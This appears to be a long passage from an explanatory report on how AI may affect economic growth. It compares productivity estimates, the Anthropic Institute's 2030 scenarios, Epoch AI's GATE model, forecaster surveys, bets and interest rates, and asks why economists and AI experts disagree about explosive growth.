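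Even large time savings for developers would barely change national productivity figures. Suppose a developer spends a third of the week writing code and AI halves that time. The same work then takes five sixths as long, so output per hour rises by 20%. If software work is 2% of the economy, national productivity gets a one-time gain of 0.4%. Spread over four years, that is 0.1 percentage points a year. By comparison, a single revision changed the official estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 by 1.3 points.

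The gain can also fail to raise the firm's output. Code written in half the time may wait just as long for someone to review it. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, but nobody measured the value of those tasks. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, but that the trends in more and less exposed sectors have changed little over time.

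### What GDP misses

GDP measures most things at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing directly, however useful it is. It can even lower GDP. Someone who drafts a letter with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 is better off, but measured spending on lawyers falls by $200. More than half of Americans use AI and few households pay for it, so the value missing from GDP could be substantial.

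Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. Statisticians often measure a service's output by its revenue, adjusted for prices. If AI lets an accountant do a tax return more thoroughly for half the fee, the price index has to reflect both the lower fee and the better work, or the statistics will understate the accountant's output.

A third problem is timing. If 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year adapting it to AI, measured productivity includes their hours but leaves out much of what they build, so the firm looks up to 5% less productive than it is. Later, when the new systems raise output, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, and it may currently be making AI's effect look smaller than it is.

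None of this could hide explosive growth. For true growth to be 15% when the statistics show 2%, they would have to leave out about $4 trillion of additional benefits every year, or about $30,000 for each American household, and people would notice gains that large.

### Slow adoption or the start of fast growth?

Slow adoption and the start of an explosion would look much the same in growth figures at this stage. Suppose using AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year. That contribution might rise by another 0.1 points each year if adoption is slow and steady, or double each year if an explosion is starting. After three years the contributions would be 0.4 and 0.8 points, a difference that an ordinary good or bad year could easily hide. After seven years they would be 0.8 and 12.8 points. National growth figures would therefore reveal an explosion only a few years before it was obvious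 to everyone.

More detailed figures could give an earlier signal. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in highly exposed sectors than in others, whether heavy investment in AI starts to coincide with higher productivity, and whether employment in exposed groups changes permanently. As of July 2026, they judged that the United States was still in a "buildout phase". A widening productivity gap between sectors would be the most informative of these signs, because a construction boom or a rising stock market wouldn't by itself make accountants and programmers produce more per hour.

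## How large are the effects in economic models?

Economists use models to estimate how large AI's effect will be, since growth figures can't yet show it, and their estimates differ widely. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) collects published estimates, including one from the consultancy McKinsey in which AI adds 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and one by Korinek and Suh in which AGI adds about 18 percentage points. Most of this spread comes from what economists assume about AI. For example, two of the best-known estimates use the same formula, but one is ten times the other.

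### The cost-saving formula

Take a task that accounts for 5% of all spending. If AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce everything it did before for 1% less, because 20% of 5% is 1%. Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 1%. In general,

productivity gain ≈ share of spending on the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on them

Economists call this Hulten's theorem. It is convenient because, for small savings, it holds however easily one task can replace another.

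Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applied the formula to AI, splitting each of its two parts into two factors. The share of affected tasks is the share that AI could help with, multiplied by the fraction of those for which using it would be profitable. The cost saving is the saving on labour, multiplied by labour's share of the cost. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) used the same four inputs with different values. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of values.

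| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction of those on which using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066 over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 0.68 points a year. Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is larger than Acemoglu's, though at most three times as large, and multiplying them together makes their result about ten times as large.

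The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether a language model could save a lot of time on each task. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study doesn't give a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume that exposed work isn't concentrated in a few sectors.

Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on the second input, the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself on 23% of suitable tasks at the costs of the time. Using that figure for a decade assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the figure to about 50% after ten years. Making only this change to Acemoglu's calculation raises the result from 0.66% to 1.4%.

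The estimates of labour savings come from a few experiments with writers, customer service staff and programmers. Aghion and Bunel included the programming study, which had the largest gain, but Acemoglu left it out because its task was very narrow.

They also compared AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year in Europe as electricity spread in the 1920s, and from 1.4% to 2.2% in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. A similar boost from AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth until the whole economy had adopted it. But this assumes that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as those technologies did, which is the point in dispute.

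### Which inputs have moved since 2024?

Both calculations estimate the effects of AI as it was in 2024. They rely on experiments with tools that suggested replies or drafted text, whereas today's agents can work on a task for hours.

Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. In both, work exposed to AI accounts for 18% to 20% of wages. However, Acemoglu's figure is for a whole decade, so if use is already that broad, the share will probably end up higher.

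Estimates of the time saved per task differ much more. In laboratory experiments, AI makes people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. Adhikari calculates that the larger speedups would add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with 0.06 from Acemoglu's inputs. The usage figures are probably too high for this purpose, because people choose to use AI for the tasks it does best, and a record of a conversation doesn't show how long they later spent checking the answer.

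Even a huge speed-up has a limited effect if it reaches few tasks. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the labour cost. With Acemoglu's other inputs, the gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.90 × 0.535, or 2.2%. If labour on those tasks were free, the gain would still be only 2.5%. These figures assume that people use tasks in fixed proportions. If each task instead kept a constant share of spending, the gain from a tenfold speed-up would be 5.8%. The elasticity of substitution therefore matters when savings are this large, but a very large effect still requires AI to reach much more of the economy.

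### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built a model in which users can vary all of these inputs, and used it to work out three scenarios for the United States in 2030, without giving probabilities for any of them. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, and some of its starting values come from the company's usage data. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* notes that nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions.

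The model describes AI with three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect (capability), how often people use it for those tasks (adoption), and the productivity gain each time they do. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of workers.

The number of workers AI displaces also depends on what share of AI use replaces workers instead of helping them, and on how many new tasks for people appear for every 100 that machines take over.

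| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI: 4%, 12% and 30%. The model's figure for mid-2026 is only 1.4%, based on AI being able to affect 14% of tasks and people using it for those tasks 10% of the time. The 10% is a judgement. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but most used it for few of their tasks.

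| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
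| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The figures in the productivity row are close to those from the cost-saving formula. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, where 0.60 is the labour share and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57. The MIT Stone Center calculates that the three productivity gains, spread over the six years from 2024, come to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. The substantial scenario's 0.51 points is a little below Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

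Output rises far more than productivity because of investment. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can do something else, so the economy has nearly the same number of workers plus the new machines. In the substantial scenario, a 14% increase in capital contributes more than five percentage points of the 8.3% gain in output.

The 15% growth in the extreme scenario comes from a rapid transition, in which the share of work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. It doesn't come from the research feedback that produces explosive growth in growth theory. In the model, AI doesn't change the share of output spent on research, and new ideas build up slowly, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low. But in their model AI can only do cognitive tasks, which make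 up 62% of all tasks, so growth would eventually slow as AI ran out of new tasks to take over.

### Who loses work, and who gains income?

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Firms need fewer of them, and those who lose their jobs have to look for work in other occupations, where they are at a disadvantage. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switches between cognitive and other work. The scenario assumes that searching for a job of the other kind is only about a quarter as effective as usual.

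Unemployment also depends on how fast pay falls. The model assumes that the gap between cognitive workers' actual pay and the level at which they would all find work halves each year. If pay adjusted at once, it would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If the gap took seven years to halve, their pay would be 3% higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed. Economists don't agree on this speed, so the forecast that cognitive workers would lose heavily is more certain than the forecast of how much of the loss would come through lower pay and how much through unemployment.

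Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their total income is the labour share multiplied by output. If output without AI is 1, then labour income is

- without AI: 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60
- in the extreme scenario: 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

Owners of capital receive the whole increase in output, and their income is 81% higher than without AI. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower, while total pay in other occupations is higher by nearly the same dollar amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the cognitive workers' income.

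This balance depends on the chosen inputs, especially the supply of capital. Workers become more valuable when machines are plentiful and cheap, but more of the gains go to capital when machines are scarce. If investors added capital only one third as readily, output would be 21% higher than without AI, but the labour share would be 41%, so labour income would be about 17% lower. If investors would supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, labour income would be about 17% higher than without AI.

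In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) extended the scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a whole would lose income only in the modest scenario, where machines replace people but add little output. Tabarrok also thinks the model makes adjustment look too hard. An occupation can shrink without anyone having to switch jobs, because accountants can retire and young people can train as nurses instead. Tabarrok accepts that this would help little by 2030. The extreme scenario's job losses all come before then.

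### What the scenarios leave out

The most important omission is robots. In the extreme scenario, wages for non-cognitive work rise by a third because machines can't do it. With capable robots, growth could be faster and last longer, but displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move to.

The model also has no policy responses, recessions or financial crises. In the model, a restaurant doesn't lay off a waiter when a laid-off worker stops eating out, so the model probably understates unemployment in the extreme scenario. It doesn't count the boost to demand from building data centres either. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres.

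Reviewers disagreed about the scenarios. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, some thought the modest one already understated what the data show, and others doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The three paths barely differ until the end of 2027, so today's growth and unemployment figures can't rule any of them out. The inputs should be more informative, because in the extreme scenario capability and adoption both have to rise steeply in the next year or two, and surveys and usage data would show it.

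### GATE: from computing power to growth

Korinek and colleagues choose how capable AI becomes. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates it from investment, in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms.
2. Developers use some of the computing power to train AI, and more training lets it do more kinds of task.
3. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers" on those tasks.
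4. Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, and part of it pays for the next round of investment.

In the model, investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Within two decades, the world has enough computing power to automate most tasks, even with cautious assumptions about research. As this happens, the world economy grows about 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its usual 3%.

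These figures depend heavily on who makes the investment decisions. In *GATE*, a single planner makes them on behalf of all households and, in the standard version, knows the future perfectly. If full automation would eventually add $100 trillion a year to output, getting it a year earlier is worth roughly $100 trillion, so spending $20 trillion seems cheap. Real companies don't know whether automation will arrive, and they would keep only part of the gains. *GATE* has optional settings that account for both problems, and using them reduces investment.

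With the default settings, the planner in Epoch AI's model immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The model projects world growth of 23% in 2027, a figure that astonished the economists who discussed it in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. 2027 is now weeks away, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than that.

The model also assumes that enough computing power can eventually automate any task, and that digital workers can replace people without needing robots. Both assumptions raise predicted growth. Leaving out progress in other technologies lowers it, but probably by much less. The model also ignores shortages of training data. Epoch AI has since said the model has more than forty parameters and optional parts that can make the simulation unstable, so it is hard to tell which assumptions produce a given result.

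Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised it as a rich framework for linking AI and investment. That seems right, and it is a better use of the model than reading growth rates from it. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) conclude more broadly from GATE that AI can produce surges in growth more easily than they had expected. But GATE assumes the second link in the chain, because AI in the model learns every task once it has enough computing power.

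The models estimate different quantities, so their results aren't directly comparable. A gain in productivity usually leads to a larger gain in output, and a high growth rate may last only a few years.

| Model | Key assumption | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Using AI pays on about 5% of tasks and saves 27% of labour costs | 10 years | Productivity +0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | Using AI pays on 30% of tasks and saves 40% of labour costs | 10 years | Productivity +6.8% |
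| Aghion and Bunel, history | AI matters as much as electricity or digital technology did | 10 years | Productivity growth +0.8 to 1.3 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | People use AI for 4% of all work | 2030 | Output +1.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | People use AI for 12% of all work | 2030 | Output +8.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% of all work, mostly without people | 2030 | Output +32.4%, growth 15% a year |
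| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Machines keep improving as they have since 1950 | 2040 | Income +4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | All machines improve as fast as computers | 2040 | Growth 13% a year |
| GATE | Enough computing power can automate any task | Roughly a decade of automation | Growth of about 6% to 60% a year |

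## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Korinek and colleagues gave no probabilities for their scenarios, and few people who build growth models do, so researchers use surveys to find out how likely people think each outcome is. The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, and economists at several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

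### The 2026 survey

Respondents divided their probability among three descriptions of what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or even days.

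A skill counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions covered only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how much firms would use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, with 45% on slow and 13% on rapid, and the public gave the rapid scenario 18%. AI experts hardly differed from economists, giving the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, compared with the economists' 61%.

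The next table gives each group's median forecast of average annual US growth over five years, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
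| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s. The United States last grew that fast over a whole decade in the 1990s. An economy on this path would be about 25% larger in 2050 than one growing at 2.5%. Economists are unsure, and typically give a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 7%. The typical AI expert gives a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed 9.3%, and so also considers 15% growth unlikely in a world with extremely capable AI.

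Economists expect larger changes in work and wealth. About 62% of American adults now work or are looking for work. The median economist expects this share to fall to 58% by 2050 overall, and to 55% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI, based on the difference between the rapid and slow scenarios. The richest tenth of households owned 71% of wealth in 2023. Economists expect that share to reach 75% by 2050, or 80% in the rapid scenario, which would be the highest level since 1939. Some forecasts are more extreme. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

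When explaining their forecasts, economists wrote mostly about what happens after AI becomes capable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), they noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

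The overall forecast of 2.5% is slightly more optimistic than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight were all about 2%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

### How much weight can the survey bear?

The researchers invited thousands of experts, but only 90 economists finished the survey, and 69 met the criteria for inclusion. They were younger, more often European and less often cited than the economists on the invitation list. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and location, and the results changed little. But nobody can adjust for whatever made some economists willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

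The newsletter Thinking Aides criticises the survey for giving members of the public demanding exercises while paying them far less than economists. They got $30 to $40 in all, while economists earned at least $500. Low pay may have led to some careless answers, and the public's forecasts were more often mathematically inconsistent than the economists'. This is a good reason to give the public's forecasts less weight, but it doesn't affect the economists' forecasts.

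Thinking Aides also objects to the survey's list of policies, which grouped a "Manhattan Project for AI" with changes in unemployment insurance. Even so, economists and the public differed most in their answers on policy. Their growth forecasts were similar, but 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

A more serious problem is that respondents saw charts of past growth while making their forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled answers towards historical rates. If so, the survey understates how much growth people would expect under conditions unlike those in the charts.

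The scenarios' descriptions of AI have also quickly become outdated. By November 2026 the best public models, with time horizons of up to 27 hours, had probably reached the slow scenario's standard for software four years early, though household robots were further behind. Opinions about AI had begun to shift by February 2026, when a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the main survey's respondents had, but the panel's economic forecasts were almost the same.

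The institute has since found that about four in five people in each group it asked expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The question was about the world in general, so a respondent could expect fast growth and still give that answer.

### What people at AI companies expect

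Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used the institute's results to argue that people underestimate exponential change. Clark thinks US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 in singularity-like conditions, meaning extremely fast technological change. But Clark also calls the idea outlandish. Output is now a little over $30 trillion, so this would require growth of about 8% or 9% a year.

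Other people in the industry give much higher figures. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, though in the sentence they quote, Douglas doesn't say how long each doubling would take.

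Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's statement, but his own forecast for 2027 is much lower. The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports that Musk thinks AI could double US growth to about 4% that year, compared with the Federal Reserve's median forecast of 2.4%. Large banks expect 1.9% to 2.5%, down from 2.6% in 2026, because they think AI investment will grow more slowly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3% to 4% a year until 2031 if there is no recession.

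| Forecaster | Period | US growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | 2027 | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Federal Reserve, median | 2027 | 2.4% |
| Musk | 2027 | Could be about 4% |
| Levanon | Until 2031, without a recession | 3% to 4% |
| Moll and Imas | Next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% |
| Clark | Until 2030 | Could be 8% or 9% |
| Amodei | Not given | Could be 10% to 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | The decade after 2024 | Could be 30% or more |

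Most of the high figures describe what could happen, while the low ones describe what the forecaster thinks most likely, so comparing them directly exaggerates the disagreement. For example, an economist who expects 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 7%, can also say that AI "could" bring 7% growth.

Leaders of AI companies also have a commercial reason to make large promises, since they need investors to pay for chips and data centres. Their views may not be typical of their industry. Karger and colleagues chose their industry respondents at random from research and engineering staff, and the AI experts' forecasts were far below Amodei's.

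Estimates differ widely even within Anthropic. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, calculates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, as reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026). If the gains spread through the economy over the next decade, productivity growth would return to roughly its late-1990s pace. But McCrory's estimate assumes today's models and patterns of use, whereas Amodei is talking about much more capable AI, so both estimates could be right.

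### What do bets and interest rates imply?

In August 2026 three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, bet $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), output has to rise 15% above its previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count.

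At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%, because 0.2 × $240,000 equals 0.8 × $60,000. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher, and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The fast-growth side may need a chance well above 20% for the bet to be worthwhile, because it would collect its winnings in a much richer country, where an extra dollar matters less. In November, EconoTimes listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among the supporters of fast growth and the economist Robin Hanson among the opponents. It also reported larger stakes for Moll, so the bet has apparently grown.

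An older bet uses a higher threshold. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, bet Ted Sanders that by 2043 either world output or world energy use would rise 30% above its previous peak in a single year. The economist Bryan Caplan also offered to bet against Barnett on explosive growth, in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Caplan expected to lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI, but he could be wrong about what AI can do and still be right about growth.

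Interest rates reflect the views of far more people. Someone who expects to be much richer in 30 years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects AI to kill everyone. If many people expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise real interest rates (rates minus inflation). A lender who was sure of 15% growth would want a real return of roughly 15% or more.

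Rates are far below that. American mortgages, which usually last 30 years, cost almost 7% in late 2026, or about 4.5% after expected inflation, and part of that covers the lender's costs and risks. Lenders clearly don't think explosive growth is certain or nearly certain.

But interest rates are a poor guide to smaller probabilities of explosive growth. Suppose 30 years of explosive growth would make savers dozens of times richer, so that an extra dollar would be almost worthless to them. A 30-year bond would then be worth having only if growth stayed ordinary. If the chance of explosive growth is p, the bond's price falls by about a fraction p, and its yearly interest rate rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30.

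| Chance of explosive growth | Added to the 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Interest rates would be only half a percentage point higher if savers saw a 20% chance of explosive growth rather than a 5% chance. Ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide that difference. Most economists already expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times over the next four months to control inflation, so a rise wouldn't show that savers had changed their minds about AI. Many savers have probably never thought about explosive growth.

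### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

Forecasters can disagree about economic growth because they expect AI to progress differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different economic effects. The economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts and sorted them into those by AI insiders and those by economists and institutions. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

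Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 79% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% |
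| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects was roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about its capabilities. The economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts was much larger than either. The pattern was the same for labour force participation, wealth and unemployment.

A rough calculation helps explain the result. A quarter of economists put the probability of the rapid scenario below about 7%, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. They expected growth to be about one percentage point higher in that scenario than in the others, so raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth. But the middle half of growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

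The finding therefore also depends on who takes part. If economists thought the rapid scenario would bring 30% growth, the same increase in its probability would add about 3.6 points to expected growth, and disagreement about capabilities would matter a great deal. Karger and colleagues have shown that economists disagree mostly about effects, but that may not be true of people who all expect capable AI to transform the economy.

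The scenarios were also broad enough that people who chose the same one could expect different things of AI. Someone who expects AI to be slightly better than people in 2030 and someone who expects superintelligence would both choose the rapid scenario. Any difference in their growth forecasts would count as disagreement about AI's effects. The problem is worse for 2050, because the scenarios don't specify how AI develops after 2030. Karger and colleagues think the ambiguity had a limited effect, since respondents' written reasons suggest that they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

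In a small pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters more directly. They asked 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience of AI research or forecasting whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. If developers use twice as much computing power and their methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

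| Question | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed the same research ability. They disagreed widely about the extreme events, which included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. They still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. Experts generally thought such an acceleration would mean AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that transformation.

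These figures are only suggestive because the study had so few participants. The median of eight answers is the average of the fourth and fifth highest, so one or two different recruits could have changed the 20% figure substantially. On several questions, individual answers differed by factors of thousands or more, and METR warns that some of its summary figures are fragile. The experts also didn't represent AI researchers in general. The gap on extreme events is more convincing than the gap between 20% and 8% because it is at least 36-fold, but the study would need many more people to establish its size.

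*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, fits the same pattern. Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy considered a future in which AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth in that future at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Both were assuming the same AI, so they disagreed about its effects. Coey similarly attributes much of the wider divide to economists' belief in weak links.

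People who already expect AI to transform the economy disagree more about when it will happen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Still, Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds of explosive growth this century.

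The evidence suggests that economists disagree with each other more about AI's effects than about its capabilities, and that the same is true of disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. Disagreement about capabilities matters more among people who think very capable AI would transform the economy. Cunningham's conclusion may still be right about company leaders, because nobody has asked them to forecast growth assuming the same AI capabilities that economists were given.

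### Why has debate changed so few minds?

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic of explosive growth, describes a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute designed to bring opposing forecasters together. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Participants read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers.

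The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5% over the discussion, while the median AI expert's was 25% both before and after. The experts' median therefore went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

Participants may have had too little time, since they also had to forecast dozens of other questions. The institute therefore ran a second study, which it called an adversarial collaboration, with 22 people who held opposing views on AI. Their forecasts still did not converge after they spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction.

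According to *Asterisk*, forecasters disagree because weak arguments on both sides leave people mostly holding the beliefs they started with. One of its examples is Jones and Tonetti's model, which a sceptic and an enthusiast can both accept while choosing assumptions that lead to very different growth.

The superforecasters' 2.5% chance of explosive growth corresponds to odds of 1 to 39, and the AI experts' 25% chance to odds of 1 to 3, which are 13 times as high. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as it is otherwise. Each group should double its odds, which would raise the superforecasters' estimate to about 5% and the AI experts' to 40%, widening the gap in percentage points. Much stronger evidence would be needed for both groups to think explosive growth likely. If the evidence were 100 times as likely in a world heading for explosive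 growth, their estimates would rise to 72% and 97%.

This explains why reasonable people can keep disagreeing, but it doesn't show whose starting beliefs are better. Superforecasters have an excellent record on political and economic questions, mostly over months or a few years, but nobody has a comparable record on unprecedented changes that would take decades.

The tournament does offer some evidence about shorter-term AI forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Spending has since grown much faster than either group in the tournament expected. This is a reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of economic growth, since a country can spend heavily on AI without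 explosive economic growth.

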